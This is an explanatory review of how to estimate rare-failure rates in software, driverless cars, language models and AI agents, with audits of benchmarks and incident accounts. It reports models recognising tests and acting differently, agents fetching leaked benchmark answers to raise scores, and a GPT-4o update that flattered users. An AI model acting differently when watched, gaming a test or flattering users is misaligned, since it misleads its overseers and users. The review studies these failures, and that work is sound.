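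These arguments do not set one limit for all software. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was then whether the simulation was accurate and the program that checked the answers could be trusted. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all. Testing works well for modest targets. For example, to show that a document classifier fails on no more than one page in 1,000, an assessor needs about 3,000 independent pages with no errors.

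### How many miles for a driverless car

Driverless cars have a much harder target, because deaths are rare even with human drivers. In the United States in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe. They used the same equation as above, solved for the number of miles:

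*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

Here *C* is the confidence level, 0.95, and *R* is the chance of driving one mile without a death, which is 1 − 0.0000000109. The numerator is −2.996 and the denominator is −0.0000000109, so *n* is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. If one death occurred during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

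Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to measure the failure rate itself, and to show that driverless cars are better than people:

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no worse than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to that of human drivers to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
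| Have an 80% chance of showing a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is much higher than the first because estimating a rate precisely requires observing many failures. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Crashes and injuries are more frequent, so their rates can be measured over fewer miles. Near misses are even more frequent, but an assessor has to show that they are related to serious accidents before using them as evidence.

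*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles and similar ones from Volvo and Mobileye used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275-million-mile figure does not use that approximation, and the error is small in the last two rows of the table because the expected number of failures is close to 100. The approximation is inaccurate for large improvements, however. For a car with 90% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula behind the last row gives about 70 million miles, but even a car with no deaths would need 275 million.

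The fleet size of 100 cars is also arbitrary. A reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts the mileage but notes that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A company would normally have that many cars on the road only after it started selling them, so most of the evidence would come from use rather than pre-release testing. The software would also change many times in 14 years, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. The comparison with human drivers changes too, since their death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

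### When test cases resemble each other

All these calculations assume that test cases are independent, but test cases often resemble one another. Suppose a company tests a chat assistant on 10,000 questions, made by writing 100 versions of each of 100 questions. If the assistant always gets the versions of a question all right or all wrong, the company has in effect run only 100 independent tests. If it then sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% rather than 0.03%.

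Most cases fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a formula for the number of independent cases that a clustered sample is worth:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Even with *ρ* at 0.1, the 10,000 questions are equivalent to about 900 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 0.33%. Testers can't estimate *ρ* from a test with no failures, because they can't see whether failures cluster. They can reduce the problem by spreading their cases evenly over different conditions.

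Failures also cluster in use. A driverless car that can't interpret a new type of temporary traffic light might drive millions of miles without encountering one. If a city then installs 200 of them, every car in the fleet may fail at every light, because all the cars run the same software. A test that never included the light would not have revealed these failures.

A common safeguard is to have a second system check the first. If each fails on one case in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on one case in 100 million. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is too optimistic, even when separate teams build the two systems, because some inputs are harder for both. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each system independently fails on 1% of the hard inputs and none of the rest. Each still fails on one case in 10,000, but both fail on one case in a million,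 a hundred times as often as if all their failures were independent. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, building several versions of a program did improve reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently.

According to the National Academies, training a machine-learning system tends to achieve a low average error by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. A random test sample contains few rare cases, so it provides the least evidence about the inputs on which the system is likely to be weakest.

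### Estimating what a test has not covered

An assessor can estimate how often unfamiliar cases will arise without knowing what they are. Suppose a delivery robot has recorded 1,000 street crossings, which its developers have sorted into types, and 80 of the types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next crossing will be of a new type as

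number of types seen once / number of cases = 80 / 1,000 = 8%

This is because 80 of the 1,000 recorded crossings were each the only one of their type. Each of those 80 would have been new to someone who had seen the other 999, so the next crossing should also have about an 8% chance of being a new type.

The method requires a random sample of the cases that arise in use. It also depends on how finely the developers divide cases into types, and it does not predict whether the robot will fail at a new type of crossing.

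*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to types of case that appear only a few times in the data. Blind-spot mass is the share of use made up of types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. If that share is 8%, and a system is 98% accurate on well-covered types and 60% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is about 95%, which makes the 60% easy to overlook.

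Pal and colleagues applied the measure to data from wearable motion sensors, which a model uses to recognise activities such as walking and falling. One dataset had 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities. When they divided the recordings finely by activity, sensor angle and intensity of movement, types with fewer than five examples made up about 95% of the data. They found almost the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code.

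Pal and colleagues interpret the match as evidence of a general problem in machine learning, but the choice of categories could produce it. Diagnosis codes are so numerous that most would have fewer than five cases among 275 admissions. In a second sensor dataset, the number of types rose from 14 to 78 when they defined types by sensor angle and intensity as well as activity, and the blind-spot mass also rose. That dataset had 1,533 recordings from only two people, and each recording overlapped the next by half, so the cases were far from independent.

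A more basic problem is that Pal and colleagues present the method as an application of Good–Turing but calculated their results by treating each type's share of the sample as its share of real use. This gives any type absent from the sample zero probability, so the results leave out the unseen cases that Good–Turing is designed to estimate. Pal and colleagues also don't report whether the models were less accurate on the poorly covered types.

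The measure is more useful as a guide to what data to collect. The first sensor dataset had 307 recordings of walking but only 122 of forward falls and 122 of backward falls. For a device meant to detect falls, extra recordings of falls would help more than extra recordings of walking.

### Forecasting rare behaviour of language models

The Good–Turing method estimates how often new kinds of case will appear. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how likely a language model is to misbehave on queries that nobody has tested. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models.

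A language model can give different answers to the same query, so one safe answer doesn't show that the query is safe. Jones and colleagues measure a query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows a particular bad behaviour. This distinguishes a query that produces the behaviour once in 100 answers from one that does so once in a million, even if the first answer to each was harmless.

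Small probabilities add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one will do so is 63%. Often, though, much of the risk comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. To predict how high these will be in a larger set, Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Their method has three steps:

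1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a small test, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

Suppose, for example, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by a third again, to −2.67 and then to −1.78. The worst query in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour in about 1.7% of answers.

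Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and checked the forecasts against 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast probability for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

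The average forecast error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Ten is a small number of points for fitting a line, and a different sample of test queries can change the forecast considerably.

To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions. A model can give the same information in many other words, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled complete answers and looked for a key term. Their forecasts of when the worst query would have more than a 50% chance of producing that term were right 75% of the time.

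The method assumes that queries in use come from the same source as the test queries. But someone trying to misuse a model would change tactics after each refusal, and Jones and colleagues did not test that. They also did not check forecasts for more than 1,000 times as many queries as the test used, because generating the real results would have cost too much. Deployed models can receive billions of queries a day, so forecasting a day's use from 1,000 test queries would mean extrapolating by a factor of millions. The tester must also choose which behaviour to measure, so the method misses kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

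### Testing dangerous scenarios more often

Testers can also measure rare failures by over-sampling hard cases and reweighting the results, a method statisticians call importance sampling. They give each failure a weight equal to the situation's share of real use divided by its share of the tests. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of tests is the estimated failure rate in real use.

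Suppose a cyclist appears suddenly from between parked cars on one drive in 10,000. A developer runs 1,000 simulated drives and includes such a cyclist in half of them. The car hits the cyclist in five of those drives and has no accidents in the other 500. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one collision per million drives. With ordinary sampling, the developer would need about a million drives to expect even one collision.

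If the weights are wrong, the estimate will be wrong. For example, if cyclists actually appear this way on one drive in 1,000, the true rate is ten times the estimate. Running more simulations would make the estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

The estimate also covers only the failures the developer knew to look for. The 500 drives without a cyclist had no failures, but by the 3/*n* rule their failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which is thousands of times the estimated rate of cyclist collisions. If a situation appears much less often in the tests than in use, a single failure in it also gets a very large weight and can change the whole result.

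Similarly, Jones and colleagues warn that a search for inputs that make a language model misbehave can find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss common ones because it covered the wrong inputs.

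## Why tests of language models and agents miss failures that users meet

A chat assistant can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong a minute later. An agent has more chances to go wrong, because each task takes many steps and one bad step can spoil the rest. Most agent benchmarks run each task once, so they can't show how much the result would change on another attempt.

### Different results on the same task

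A test that runs each task once can give about the same score to two agents that fail in different ways. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of completing any task, independently on each run. If someone gives it the same task five days in a row, the chance of no failures is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Another agent also averages 90%, but it always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Its users can learn which task it fails and stop assigning it.

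Repeated runs can distinguish between two agents that have the same average success rate. Suppose one agent has an independent 90% chance of completing each task on each attempt, while another always completes 90% of the tasks and never completes the rest. Testers use pass@*k* for the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^*k* for the share that it completes every time. The first agent scores almost 100% on pass@5 but 59% on pass^5, while the second scores 90% on both. A developer who reports only pass@*k* therefore makes the erratic agent look better than the dependable one.

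Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this and other properties that average accuracy hides. The team, from Princeton University, took four dimensions from the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of time and money |
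| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of violations |

Discrimination is the AUROC of the agent's stated confidence, which measures how well that confidence ranks successes above failures. The Brier score is based on the squared difference between confidence and result, so it penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

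The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%. They also designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy, so their "reliability" differs from the probability of doing a task correctly. An agent that always fails can get a perfect score on some of the metrics.

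Outcome consistency shows how. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its runs of a task, its score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An early version of the paper used a formula that gave −0.25 for any mix of successes and failures in five runs, then rounded that up to zero, so an agent that failed once got the same score as one that failed twice. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the published version corrects it.

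Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent plays a customer-service worker who talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

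The researchers turned off random word choice in the models where they could. The results still varied between runs, which the researchers attribute to causes such as rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic and changes in server load. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

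Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to nil on GAIA. Calibration and compliance with rules improved most. Agents handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when an instruction was reworded, which happens constantly in real use.

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, the most accurate agent completed 80.0% of tasks and had an overall reliability of 0.85, while the least accurate completed 16.7% and had a reliability of 0.69. The difference in reliability is smaller partly because a score that starts at 0.69 has little room to rise. Compared with the least accurate agent, the most accurate one was about a quarter as far from a perfect score on accuracy and about half as far on reliability, so reliability still improved less than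 accuracy, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

The separate metrics are more informative. Outcome consistency was 0.85 for the most accurate agent and 0.80 for the least accurate, which mostly failed on the same tasks every time. The most accurate agent scored only 0.54 on discrimination, where 0.5 is chance, so its stated confidence would barely help a user decide which answers to check.

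The team also added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to the dashboard. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. They were also slightly more reliable on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and the team ran each with only one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools. Another scaffold might retry failed steps or check results, and so produce different results. How much inconsistency matters also depends on whether someone checks the output before it takes effect. A programmer can discard a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, but an unattended agent pays a refund without anyone checking it first.

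### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Repeating a test doesn't help if the test marks right answers wrong. Of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as incorrect answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results. An incorrect answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Accuracy was much higher on the 26 tasks than on all 50, and calibration was better too.

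Coding benchmarks have had the same trouble on a larger scale. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 public software projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a fault and the program's code from before the repair, and writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. Automated tests that the model can't see then check whether the patch works. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older collection and remove the defective ones.

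OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that many defects remained in the benchmark. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they judged 59.4% of these problems to be faulty. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct patch need not have. One test, for example, required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

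That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no legitimate patch could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which means much of the apparent room for improvement may not have existed. However, the audit covered only problems that were hard for the model, so it can't show how many of the other 362 had tests so weak that bad patches passed.

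Some models had also seen the answers, because developers train models on public websites, where the benchmark's problems and their repairs are posted. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some problems. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so a second model checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the problems the models had seen. It found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description.

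Tests that are too strict lower a model's score, while leaked answers and weak tests raise it. Correcting the score requires knowing the size of each effect, which differs between models because their training data differ.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a similar audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were faulty and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter had not flagged.

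If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some broken ones, and these would account for at least ten percentage points of its score. Some tests may have been too weak to detect an incomplete patch, a fault that the engineers found in 9.4% of all tasks. Models may also have guessed or recalled requirements that the description left out. A model can't guess or recall requirements that a user has never stated.

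### Code that passes tests but not review

Even a sound automated test checks only part of what a user needs. Software maintainers also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break something elsewhere. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards twice.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. It passed the projects' own tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff read 15 of the patches, four of which had passed, and found none that a maintainer could accept without changes. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. They were still useful, because METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each one, about a third of the time the tasks had originally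 taken.

That comparison was small, and the reviewers knew they were reading an agent's code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) fixed both problems. (Programmers submit patches as pull requests, or "PRs", and merging a patch into "main" means accepting it.) Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automated tests.

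Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR used that rate as the baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than on the automated tests. Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

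Some patches were rejected for style, but others were rejected because they broke other code or failed to fix the original fault. The gap could also be growing, since the adjusted scores rose about 10 points a year less than the automated ones. However, that difference was smaller and not statistically significant when METR counted only the models that were the best when they were released.

METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no reviewer comments, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch several times. Better instructions might remove many of the style problems. But a manager would be badly wrong to read a score of 60% as meaning that the agent will close 60% of the company's bug reports unaided.

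METR's data seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit on one point. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one of the problems. If overly strict tests were as common as OpenAI found, one might expect more valid patches. However, a patch can be wrong even when the test is also unfair, and 27 problems from three projects are too few to establish whether the findings conflict.

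### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. It can come from clues such as an artificial scenario, a familiar question or a file name. The change in behavior need not be an attempt to mislead, since a model trained on thousands of benchmark problems may have learned to respond to that style of problem in a particular way.

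Predicting failures in use from test results assumes that the system behaves the same in both settings. Suppose a chat assistant gets through 10,000 safety tests without a failure, but recognises 8,000 of them as tests and is more careful when it does. Only the other 2,000 are evidence about ordinary use, so by the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, instead of 0.03%. If the assistant recognises every test, no number of passed tests can put an upper bound on its failure rate with users, unless the assessor can show that recognising a test doesn't change its behaviour.

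Ordinary distribution shift can have a similar effect, but testers can reduce it by collecting test cases that resemble real requests. This may not prevent evaluation awareness, because a test case can match a real request in every way that matters to the user and still contain a clue that it is a test.

A Princeton team found behaviour of this kind when it checked how its agents had worked on GAIA. Some file paths contained the benchmark's name, and in many runs agents went straight to a website that held a copy of the questions and answers. This can raise a test score, but it doesn't help a user whose new problem has no published answer. The team removed the name, blocked the sites and took the answers out of a file that agents could open. Because it made these changes together, it can't tell how much the name had mattered. Agents could also have found the copies by searching for the wording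 of a question.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified includes a less clear case. While solving one problem, GPT-5.2 wrote in its working notes that "Hidden tests will check new behavior", and it correctly recalled a feature that the tests required but the problem description didn't. The model evidently expected automated checks, but so do professional programmers, because most projects run tests on every patch. The remark therefore doesn't prove that the model thought it was being evaluated. It also doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would have written different code if it hadn't expected the checks.

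METR read the patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had passed the tests and found none written specifically to satisfy them. This is only weak reassurance, because the agent couldn't see the tests and would have had difficulty writing such a patch. METR excluded several other runs in which the agent found the finished human repair online.

To measure the effect properly, a tester has to give a model the same tasks with and without the clues and compare its behaviour. Comparing the tests a model recognised with those it didn't isn't enough, because extreme scenarios may be easier to recognise and may also make the model behave more carefully, whether or not it recognises them as tests. Developers can also compare how often models take real and replayed conversations for tests, which a later section covers.

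### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of failures that reached users despite testing. New training caused the failures at OpenAI, and server faults caused those at Anthropic.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

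OpenAI had tested the update on collections of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, with good results. Its safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user might do, along with some sensitive subjects such as suicide. Staff experienced in designing the model's behaviour talked to the updated model at length. A small number of real users also tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving each to different people, and they seemed to like the new version.

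None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although its researchers were working on related problems. Some staff who tried the model said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their vague unease and favourable metrics, and it released the update.

The A/B test is the most instructive part because it avoided the usual weaknesses of a benchmark. Real users were doing real tasks, so the operational profile was about right. Its fault was that OpenAI measured success by signs of approval, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button and preferences between two answers. A person who has just had a bad idea praised may well click thumbs-up, and any harm comes later.

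The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals used in training. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company therefore relied partly on approval both to train the model and to evaluate it, and a test can't detect a bias it shares with the training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account written just after the event, also attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

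After the general release, OpenAI monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Because 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, two days of general release gave OpenAI far more evidence than a small trial could.

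Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when it can't measure them precisely, and planned a trial stage in which volunteers could comment before launch. The new tests should catch a repeat of this failure, but they might miss a different change in the model's character. A tester's sense that something is off could then again be the only warning.

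### Anthropic's server faults

In August and September 2025, some answers from Anthropic's Claude models got worse even though the models had not changed. Anthropic runs the models on several types of computer hardware, and three overlapping faults in that hardware and its software caused the problem. Benchmark scores from before August could not have predicted these failures, because the faults arose later and outside the models.

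InfoQ (2025), a news site for software developers, summarised the three faults. The first sent some requests to servers set up for a different length of text. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, corrupted how some servers chose each next piece of text. The third, a hidden bug in a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for the hardware), affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

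Users noticed the faults first, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) dates their earliest complaints to early August. At that point the company found it hard to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began to investigate only in late August, after they had persisted and become more frequent. Even then, the complaints did not point to a single cause, because each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware. As late as 12 September, Anthropic added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models listed in *Model output quality* (2025), its public notice about the incident.

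A fault that affects only some servers is easy to miss in an average. If it spoils one answer in ten on servers that handle 16% of requests, it spoils 1.6% of all answers. A test of 500 questions on which a model normally scores 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a drop of 1.6 points would look like chance. If the test ran only on unaffected servers, the score would not drop.

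Some users got bad answers much more often than the average suggests, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later messages in the exchange were likely to go there too. In the example, those users would get a bad answer one time in ten, while most others would notice nothing. Exposure also depended on where people bought access. On Google's cloud service, the routing fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

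Engineers could easily recognise the corrupted output once they knew what to look for, because it included Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers and obvious errors in code. Anthropic reversed the setting on 2 September and, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. A company can run this check on any output because it doesn't need a reference answer, but it would not catch a fluent answer that is slightly worse than it should be.

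OpenAI found its problem in a few days and Anthropic took weeks, although both had complaints from users. OpenAI's sycophantic update changed one model for everybody at a known time, so staff could compare feedback from before and after. Anthropic's faults were intermittent, overlapped and affected different customers. To separate such faults, engineers need to know which server and software version produced each answer, and how many answers from each server and version drew no complaints.

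## Estimating accuracy in use when correct answers are unknown

A machine-learning system's output may be wrong even if nobody complains about it. The system produces outputs at once, but the correct answers may come late, cost money to obtain or never come. A lender finds out over several years whether a borrower repays. A hospital may have to pay a specialist to read a scan again. Nobody may ever check a chat assistant's summary of a contract.

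An assessor usually has test cases with known correct answers, called labels, as well as unlabelled cases from use and the system's outputs on both. Several methods combine these to estimate accuracy in use, and each relies on an assumption about how the cases from use differ from the test cases.

### Reweighting the test results

The reweighting that corrects for deliberately over-sampled scenarios can also help when a test set has the wrong mix by accident. In this method, importance weighting, the assessor works out the weights from the unlabelled inputs:

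estimated error rate = (*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ) / *n*

For each of the *n* test cases, *e* is 1 if the system was wrong and 0 if it was right. The weight *w* is the proportion of inputs of that kind in use, divided by their proportion in the test.

Suppose a test set for a wildlife camera has 800 daytime photographs, with 16 errors, and 200 night photographs, with 30 errors. The test error rate is 4.6%. In use, 60% of photographs are taken at night, so each night photograph in the test set gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.2, or 3, and each daytime photograph gets 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The estimated error rate in use is (16 × 0.5 + 30 × 3) / 1,000, or 9.8%. This estimate depends mostly on the 200 night photographs, so its 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the test error rate.

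The reweighted estimate is right only if the model does as well on night photographs in use as on those in the test. It can't cover fog if the test had no foggy photographs, because there are no results to reweight. The weights depend on the kind of shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that after label shift, the assessor should weight each test case by how much more or less common its correct answer has become.

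One simple version of the method groups cases by the model's confidence and reweights those groups, because most inputs don't come already sorted into categories like day and night.

### Counting low-confidence answers

A classifier, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, normally gives each answer a probability, and the highest probability is its confidence. If the model were well calibrated in use, its average confidence would equal its accuracy. But a model well calibrated on familiar data is often overconfident on new data.

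Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which does not take the probabilities at face value:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled data.
2. Find the confidence threshold that puts the same share of those cases below it.
3. Count the share of unlabelled cases from use that fall below the same threshold. This is the estimated error rate.

For example, suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 labelled cases wrong, and its confidence is below 0.70 in exactly 100 of the 1,000, so the threshold is 0.70. If 2,300 of 10,000 cases in use fall below 0.70, the estimated error rate is 23%.

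ATC can estimate accuracy correctly even when some answers below the confidence threshold are right and some above it are wrong, as long as there are equal numbers of each. In a simplified mathematical problem, Garg and colleagues showed that ATC overestimates accuracy if the clearest cases disappear from the new data, because the two numbers are then no longer equal.

The researchers first recalibrated each model on familiar data. On rebuilt and naturally different versions of ImageNet, estimates from the better version of ATC differed from the true accuracy by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence and 6.5 for importance weighting. This version did much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar types, as when a model that learned to recognise dogs from some breeds is tested on others. Its average error on four such datasets ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points,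 though the other methods did even worse.

### Accuracy and agreement on the line

An assessor can also use the results of other models. Taori and colleagues had worked out what accuracy to expect on new data from a model's standard score, and Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely such a relation holds, using more than 3,000 models. They converted each accuracy to a probit, its position on a bell curve in standard deviations. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, the models lay close to a straight line:

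probit(new accuracy) = *a* × probit(old accuracy) + *b*

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) later fitted the line for ImageNet and the rebuilt ImageNetV2, with *a* = 0.946 and *b* = −0.309. The best model in the experiment by Recht and colleagues scored 82.9% on the old images, a probit of 0.950. For the new images, the line predicts a probit of 0.946 × 0.950 − 0.309 = 0.590, or 72.2%, which matches the model's actual score. For AlexNet, the line predicts 43.9%, and the actual score was 44.0%.

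Miller and colleagues found similarly close linear relations for satellite images from later years and for several rebuilt or altered datasets. Tissue slides from a new hospital were an exception. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accurate on the new ones. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the relation can even reverse when training data contain wrong labels and irrelevant features, so that models that are more accurate on old data are less accurate on new data.

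Fitting the line requires labelled new data for at least some models, which the assessor doesn't have. Baek and colleagues avoided this by using agreement, the share of cases on which two models give the same answer, which needs no labels. They found that when accuracy follows a line, agreement between neural networks follows nearly the same one. Their method therefore has four steps:

1. Collect at least three neural networks for the same task and measure their accuracy on labelled old data.
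2. For each pair, measure agreement on the old data and on the unlabelled new data.
3. Convert the agreement figures to probits and fit a line.
4. Apply that line to each model's old accuracy.

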